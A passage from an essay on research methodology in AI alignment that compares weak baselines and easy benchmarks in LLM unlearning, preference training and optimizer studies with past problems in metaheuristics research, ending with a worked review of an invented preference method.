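where M(x) is the list of activations at one layer, u is a random vector and c sets its size. When the model reads a text from the forget set, training moves the activations toward this meaningless vector. For other texts, it keeps them close to their original values.

Many of these methods have close relatives, several of which Fan and colleagues point out:

| Method | What it does to the forget set | Close relative |
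|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss | NegGrad, from earlier work on classifiers |
| NPO | Raises the loss, but less as the answer becomes unlikely | DPO without the preferred answer |
| SimNPO | Does the same without the original model | SimPO |
| RMU | Moves activations toward a random vector | Earlier methods that added randomness to the forget data |
| RR | Moves activations away from their original direction | RMU, with cosine similarity in place of distance |

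Some renaming therefore occurs in unlearning research too. Zhang and colleagues also mention D²O, a method from the same period with a formula similar to NPO's. But they openly present NPO as DPO with a part missing and work out its relation to gradient ascent themselves, which metaheuristics researchers usually left to critics. Unlearning research more often suffers from tests that are too easy. An engineer can learn a good deal about an optimizer from its average performance on varied problems, but a model's average performance on ordinary questions may not reveal that a single rewording brings dangerous knowledge back.

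### Benchmarks that were too easy

Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, dominate unlearning research. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on the full set and then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that models pick up in ordinary training. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%.

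*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found earlier tests limited and ad hoc. It examined a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The model did much worse than the original model on its developers' test, but the gap was smaller on trivia questions.

Later that year, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. Of 72 papers on unlearning from 2024, 82% tested the forget set and the retain set with separate questions. Thaker and colleagues made small changes of a kind that ordinary use might involve:

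- They asked about a forgotten TOFU author and a retained one in the same prompt. One method refused to answer either question, and another answered both correctly.
- They replaced one wrong option in harmless WMDP control questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. The original model generally did slightly better, but the accuracy of an RMU model fell by 28 points, nearly to the level of guessing.

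They also got near-perfect results on TOFU without unlearning anything, using a filter that blocks any exchange containing a forgotten author's name. This works because every TOFU question-answer pair contains the author's name. The filter was right on 99.7% to 100% of the forget set and all of the retain set. Such a filter can be useful in a product, but it fails when a user describes an author without giving the name. It scores well on TOFU much as a program that evaluates only the middle of the search space scores well on test functions whose optimum is there.

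The problem seems to have persisted. When *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) used a broader set of questions, every method it tested appeared to forget less and retain less.

### Removed or only hidden

A model may fail a question because it has lost the knowledge or because it no longer uses it. Deeb and Roger (2024) separated these possibilities in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They used facts, such as the years of unrelated events, where knowing one does not help in guessing another. They applied unlearning to all the facts, divided them into five groups, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had removed the facts in the fifth group, retraining on the others should not bring them back.

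They measured success by a recovery rate, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For example, accuracies of 63% and 70% would give a rate of 90%. With settings that kept the model's other abilities nearly intact, gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers each had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge from ordinary training, so they had made most of that knowledge hard to reach without removing it.

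For random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model themselves, the rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, little more than guessing would give. They suspect that knowledge added in a short extra stage of training is easier to remove. TOFU teaches models about its fictional authors this way, so it may make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for dangerous knowledge.

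Recovery tests can also be too harsh. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment in which a little further training raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost the original 64.4%. They point out that such training might teach the model answers instead of uncovering them. To show this can happen, they trained a model older than the TOFU dataset on multiple-choice questions about some of the dataset's fictional authors. The model's accuracy on questions about other fictional authors, whom it could not have known about, rose significantly, apparently because the questions contained clues.

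This objection applies less to Deeb and Roger's study. They checked that a model which had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining on some of them. They also removed overlapping questions from WMDP, though real facts are harder to confirm as unrelated than random birthdays.

### Many methods under one protocol

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, put the main methods and benchmarks into one software package. They compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials each. They ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of their scores for forgetting, privacy (how hard it is to tell that the model ever saw the data) and usefulness on other tasks. The last column adds the ordinary mean for comparison.

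| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

Gradient difference ranks last of the eight methods by the harmonic mean but would rank second by the ordinary mean. NPO's low rank also depends on privacy, which Dorna and colleagues left out of the tuning because developers usually cannot measure it. They acknowledge that different ranking schemes can produce very different orders.

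They also tested the measures on 30 models that had the knowledge and 30 that did not. The AUC for telling the two groups apart ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across 12 measures. A common measure, which counts the words an answer shares with the correct answer, scored 0.79.

Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP biology, using written answers as well as multiple-choice ones. NPO and RMU looked equally good on multiple choice, at 28% and 27%. The original model's written answers contained the correct information 70% of the time, compared with 16% for RMU and 2% for NPO. NPO's advantage came partly from broken text, and in one example its whole answer was a repeated string of characters. NPO also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test to 46%, compared with 60% for RMU. Fan and colleagues judged RMU to have the best balance, ahead of SimNPO, which Fan and Sijia Liu had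 helped to invent.

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) add a check on neighbouring knowledge, such as ordinary virology when the target is dangerous biology. They applied twelve methods to four models. These results are for WMDP on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Drops are percentages of the original accuracy, and a drop of about 55% on the target means the model is guessing.

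| Method | Drop on target knowledge | Drop on neighbouring knowledge | Points regained after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | −0.5% | 0.0% | Under 1 |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 27.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | At most 1.2 |

RSV, a recent method based on random perturbations, changed almost nothing, as did two other methods. Gradient ascent seemed to resist retraining only because it had ruined the model. A benchmark that reported only loss of target knowledge and resistance to retraining would have ranked it first of these four. Results also varied between models. RMU, which was fairly selective here, had almost no effect on the internal workings of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

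Researchers have begun similar comparisons for models that handle images as well as text. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tests ten methods under one protocol and criticizes earlier studies for using few baselines. However, it selects the best saved version of each model using the same data on which it reports scores, so those scores are probably too high.

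## Which lessons carry over to alignment research

Research on preference training, sparse autoencoders and unlearning has some of the faults that critics found in metaheuristics, including weak baselines, lucky runs and benchmarks that reward a shortcut. How far these faults spread will depend partly on who checks the papers, what earns researchers credit, how much it costs to test a new variant, and whether anyone relies on the results.

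### Who checks the papers

Metaphor-based algorithms often appeared in engineering journals, where reviewers may not have known the older methods. Alignment researchers mostly submit to machine learning conferences, whose reviewers are more likely to recognise a variant of DPO. But these conferences are growing fast. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the theoretical computer science conference STOC, reports that ICLR, a major machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. At three reviews per paper, the 2027 submissions would require 180,000 reviews. The organisers would have to recruit less experienced reviewers or give each reviewer more papers, and either could make reviewers more likely to miss an older equivalent of a submitted method.

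Many alignment papers appear first on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Avasthi (2026) notes that arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period. Volunteer moderators screen the papers for basic standards but do not referee them.

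Alignment researchers also publish on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. No editor has to accept a post, which makes negative results easier to publish. The Google DeepMind team reported its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders this way. Readers can dispute a post in the comments the same day, but nobody qualified has to check it, so a weak baseline may go unnoticed.

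### Credit, costs and users

Campelo and Aranha offer the history of metaphor-based algorithms as a case study for other fields, because most academic disciplines reward frequent publication. Alignment researchers also need papers to get jobs, and "our method beats DPO" is probably easier to publish than "DPO was good enough". It is unclear how much this pressure distorts their work. At least some of them get credit for testing their own ideas severely, since people who had helped develop SAE variants also worked on the studies that found SAEs did worse than simple probes.

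A new variant is easy to invent in either field and often changes only one line of a formula, but testing it fairly costs much more in alignment research than in optimization. An optimization researcher can run ten algorithms on the sphere function with a laptop. In preference training, trying six values of β with each of four learning rates takes 24 training runs per method, or 192 for eight methods, each on a model that may have billions of parameters. A researcher who copies a competitor's settings from an earlier paper avoids 23 of the 24 runs for that method. Alignment researchers therefore have a stronger financial reason to skip tuning their baselines.

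On the other hand, a company loses money if it chooses a poor method for a model it releases, so it has good reason to run its own comparisons, although it doesn't have to publish them. It is also more likely to notice some faults than others, because users complain about bad answers but may never discover that an unlearning method has hidden dangerous knowledge rather than removed it.

### Ten faster optimizers and a well-tuned AdamW

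Companies have been cautious about new methods for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model. The standard optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights) is AdamW. Inventors of newer optimizers had claimed to reach the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast, and in one case three times as fast. A true twofold speedup would nearly halve the cost of pretraining, yet few companies had switched. The main exception was the developer of Kimi K2, which used a variant of the optimizer Muon.

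Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each one by varying one setting at a time, keeping any change that helped, and stopping when no further change did. They measured each optimizer's speedup over AdamW as the amount of text AdamW needed to reach a given loss, divided by the amount that optimizer needed.

The baseline's tuning strongly affects the measured speedup. Suppose a competing optimizer needs 16 billion tokens of text, a badly tuned AdamW needs 40 billion, and a well-tuned AdamW needs 20 billion. The competitor is 2.5 times as fast as the badly tuned AdamW but only 1.25 times as fast as the well-tuned one. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast in a recipe that many inventors of new optimizers had used as their baseline.

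No competitor was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast and no longer gave better results on other tasks. Soap's inventors, who had tuned AdamW separately, made the most accurate of the earlier claims. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

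The same problem had arisen earlier with LAMB, a program whose inventors claimed that it outperformed Adam, AdamW's predecessor, when each training step used a very large batch of examples. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that in one test, a carefully tuned Adam reached a loss of 1.277, compared with 1.342 for LAMB.

Even careful comparisons can disagree. Around the time of Wen and colleagues' study, another study ranked Muon below two competitors, including one that Muon had beaten in their tests. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the other study's smaller batches. They did not test models larger than 1.2 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the programs compare at the scale of the largest commercial models.

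### Whether a safety score measures safety

Researchers who compare pretraining programs agree that a lower loss is better. Alignment researchers also have to establish that their scores measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is. They used three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
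2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

They arranged the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. These are some of the results:

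| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes between two answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
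| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Several of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least as strongly as the tests of general ability correlated with one another, which was about 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore raise a TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then report the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not the developer intends to mislead. The negative correlations are more worrying because they mean that more capable models tended to behave worse.

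A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something else. The developers of the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, in which case their models would score high on both capability and safety. The study also compared different models, whereas a paper on a new training method usually applies two methods to the same model. Ren and colleagues make this point about the Brier score, which penalises a model for being confident and wrong. Across models, the score mostly follows accuracy, but it may still be useful for comparing two methods of correcting one model's confidence.

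A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, since scores assigned by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero. The later test of unlearning measures was more direct, because the researchers knew which models had the knowledge in question. Still, Ren and colleagues' recommendation to report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability is easy to follow once a range of models has been scored.

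### Where the comparison with metaheuristics fails

Better comparisons would help alignment research less than they helped optimization, unless the measures also improve. Anyone can compute a solution's error on the sphere function exactly, and a fair test can settle which of two optimizers does better on a given function. In preference training, the score may come from a judge that is right about 70% of the time, and people may disagree about what a better answer is. Two careful teams of alignment researchers can reach opposite conclusions because they chose different measures.

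Acronyms in alignment research also obscure a method's origins less than metaphors do. A reader can guess that Dr. GRPO modifies GRPO, but nothing in the name of the whale optimization algorithm suggests that it reuses a formula from the grey wolf optimizer. Papers on preference training normally print the loss function and compare it with DPO's. A campaign against names would therefore achieve little in this field.

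Some variety is also useful. Four of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested, including Muon and Soap, treat a layer's weights as a table rather than as separate numbers. All four were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to about half a billion parameters, and consistently beat the optimizers that didn't. The claims for some of them were exaggerated, but the shared idea was good, and researchers might have missed it if journals had refused new optimizers. Alignment is a younger field with fewer established answers, so its researchers have even more reason to try many approaches, provided they can later find out which ones worked.

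### Plain descriptions and older equivalents

An inventor can take an idea from anywhere and still describe the result in ordinary terms. August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms, said the idea came from a daydream about a snake eating its own tail. Campelo and Aranha point out that chemists do not describe benzene in terms of snakes.

In metaheuristics, plain descriptions let researchers see that algorithms with different metaphors used the same formula. Plain descriptions did not improve the experiments, though. The "metaphor-free" Runge Kutta optimizer, for example, has a centre bias. Alignment researchers already describe most methods plainly, but their notation is inconsistent. Authors could write each new method as an explicit change to DPO, GRPO or another standard method, which would take perhaps an hour.

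Looking for an older equivalent takes longer, and its benefits in metaheuristics were mixed. Weyland's analysis settled how harmony search was related to evolution strategies, but many people had already invested in the algorithm and continued to use it. A check before publication would probably have more effect. In alignment research, inventors sometimes compare their methods with older ones themselves, as NPO's inventors did when they derived its relation to gradient ascent. Outsiders have also sorted dozens of preference methods into families.

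Matching a new method to an older one mainly takes expert time, because someone has to know or find the older method. STOC's organisers expect that language models can help reviewers check previous work. A reviewer would still have to verify the algebra and judge whether a match is exact.

### Equal tuning, altered benchmarks and ablation

There is strong evidence in both fields that methods should be tuned equally before they are compared. In the METAFOR experiments, tuning improved the average rank of differential evolution enough to reverse many comparisons. Some alignment researchers have tuned every method equally, but others still run competing methods with settings from earlier papers.

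Wen and colleagues' procedure could reduce the amount of tuning needed. They tuned every setting on small models, then identified the ones whose best value changed with the size of the model or the amount of data. On larger models they retuned only those, which were the learning rate for Muon and four settings for AdamW. This may work less well for preference training, because DPO's best settings also vary with the training data and the benchmark. Researchers who cannot do full tuning can at least give every method the same number of runs and report that number.

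Altering a benchmark to remove an accidental pattern was probably the most productive test in metaheuristics. Moving the best point of each function showed that about half of the algorithms Kůdela tested had relied on its original position, and the test required no knowledge of how they worked. Alignment researchers have made similar changes, such as correcting for answer length or asking in the same prompt about an author the model was meant to forget and one it was meant to retain. They usually do so after someone has noticed a particular flaw, not as a routine part of every evaluation.

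Altering a benchmark is harder in alignment research because the change must leave the correct answer the same, which shifting the sphere function does automatically. Shortening an answer might remove a useful warning, so someone has to check the altered answers. The alterations also remove only the patterns that the benchmark's designers thought of, and a model can still exploit others.

Ablation has the clearest record of separating useful parts from useless ones, as it did for the features added to L-SHADE. It is well suited to alignment variants, because most change only one or two parts of an older method. Testing every combination takes four versions for two changes but 32 for five, and each version needs its own tuning. Removing one change at a time takes only six versions for five changes, but it can miss interactions between them.

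### Catalogues and submission rules

The Evolutionary Computation Bestiary made the number of metaphor-based algorithms hard to ignore, but there is no sign that it reduced it. Some inventors asked to be included, and Campelo and Aranha could not tell whether the inventors had missed the critical tone or thought that any publicity was good.

A catalogue of components would be more useful to alignment researchers than a list of names. Each entry could list which standard method an algorithm modifies, which parts it changes, and whether anyone has tested it against a tuned baseline. Surveys and shared software packages already do some of this for preference training and unlearning. A catalogue would need steady maintenance, which is hard to sustain, and even the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary had a backlog.

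Rules for authors have a weaker record. Optimization journals that rejected empty metaphors could not stop authors from publishing elsewhere. A few large conferences publish much of machine learning research, so a rule they all adopted might have more effect, though it would not cover preprints or forum posts.

The newest rules are a response to the volume of papers. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers per calendar month and to have at most three active submissions at a time (Gault, 2026). Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers. In its announcement, arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and called the limit a stopgap.

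The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects. Five people who write every paper together could still submit ten a month. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, but October is a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the limit slowed the growth. Avasthi objects that, under the limit, how much science becomes public depends on how much time moderators have, even when AI tools help people do sound work faster.

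STOC's 2027 rules are aimed partly at authors who use AI to produce results they do not understand. Each author can appear on at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and everyone may use language models if they disclose it. For every paper, an author must record a 20- to 30-minute talk. The *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers skip the talk, but also let them reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

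The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without limits. The public list has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number. Watching a 20-minute talk for each would take 555 hours. The talks may discourage careless submissions, but they would not have stopped harmony search, because its inventor could have explained it. Public submissions are more promising for detecting renamed methods, because outside experts can point out an equivalent method before the conference accepts the paper.

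Neither set of rules requires a strong baseline. The 2015 policy of the *Journal of Heuristics* came closer. An alignment conference could use a short form to ask for the same information about components and tuning. Reviewers would have to check the answers, adding to their workload.

### A worked review of an invented method

The following method, paper and results are invented. "Lighthouse preference optimization" compares a language model to a ship steering toward the brighter of two lights. For each pair of answers, it minimizes

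L = −log( a^β / (a^β + k × b^β) )

where a is the preferred answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, b is the same ratio for the rejected answer, and k is 2. The paper claims that this loss makes models more honest. Its test has 1,000 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The Lighthouse model chooses the true answer 70% of the time and a DPO model 62%.

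A reviewer can start by removing the lights and the ship. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a^β gives

L = −log σ( β × (log a − log b) − log k )

If k is 1, this is exactly DPO. If k is 2, the loss subtracts 0.69 from DPO's margin, so the model must separate the two answers further to reach the same loss. With a = 2, b = ½ and β = 0.1, as in the earlier DPO example, raising k from 1 to 2 increases the loss from 0.626 to 1.008 under both Lighthouse formulas.

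SimPO also subtracts a fixed target, so Lighthouse combines DPO's margin with SimPO's target. The reviewer should still search for an earlier paper that combined them. Because DPO is Lighthouse with k = 1, one comparison of the two with equal tuning serves as both a baseline test and an ablation of the only new part.

The paper tried 24 settings for Lighthouse but ran DPO once, with settings from an earlier paper. The reviewer asks for the same 24 settings to be tried for DPO, with the best chosen on separate questions. The reviewer also notices that the true answer is the longer one in 700 of the 1,000 questions, so a program that always chose the longer answer would score 70%, as much as Lighthouse. The revised paper changes the answers to 200 questions, so that the true answer is longer in exactly half of the 1,000, and trains each model five times with its best settings.

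| Test | Lighthouse | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 70% | 62% |
| Equal tuning | 70% | 67% |
| Equal tuning, balanced lengths, average of five runs | 61% | 60% |

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the remaining lead of one point could easily be luck.

The published comparison took 25 training runs. The fair one takes 56, which covers 24 settings for each method and four more runs of each method's best setting. The algebra and the check on answer length require no training, so the reviewer should ask for those first.

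The test also cannot distinguish dishonesty from ignorance, because a model may choose a false answer when it does not know the true one. Researchers could first ask both models the questions neutrally, keep those that both answer correctly, and then ask them again with a user who insists on the false answer. A model that switches to the false answer has failed a test of honesty rather than of knowledge.

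The reviewer recommends dropping the name and the claim about honesty, and reporting the experiment as a test of adding a fixed target to DPO. If the lead on the balanced questions had been three points, the target would have deserved further study, but still as a modification of DPO.
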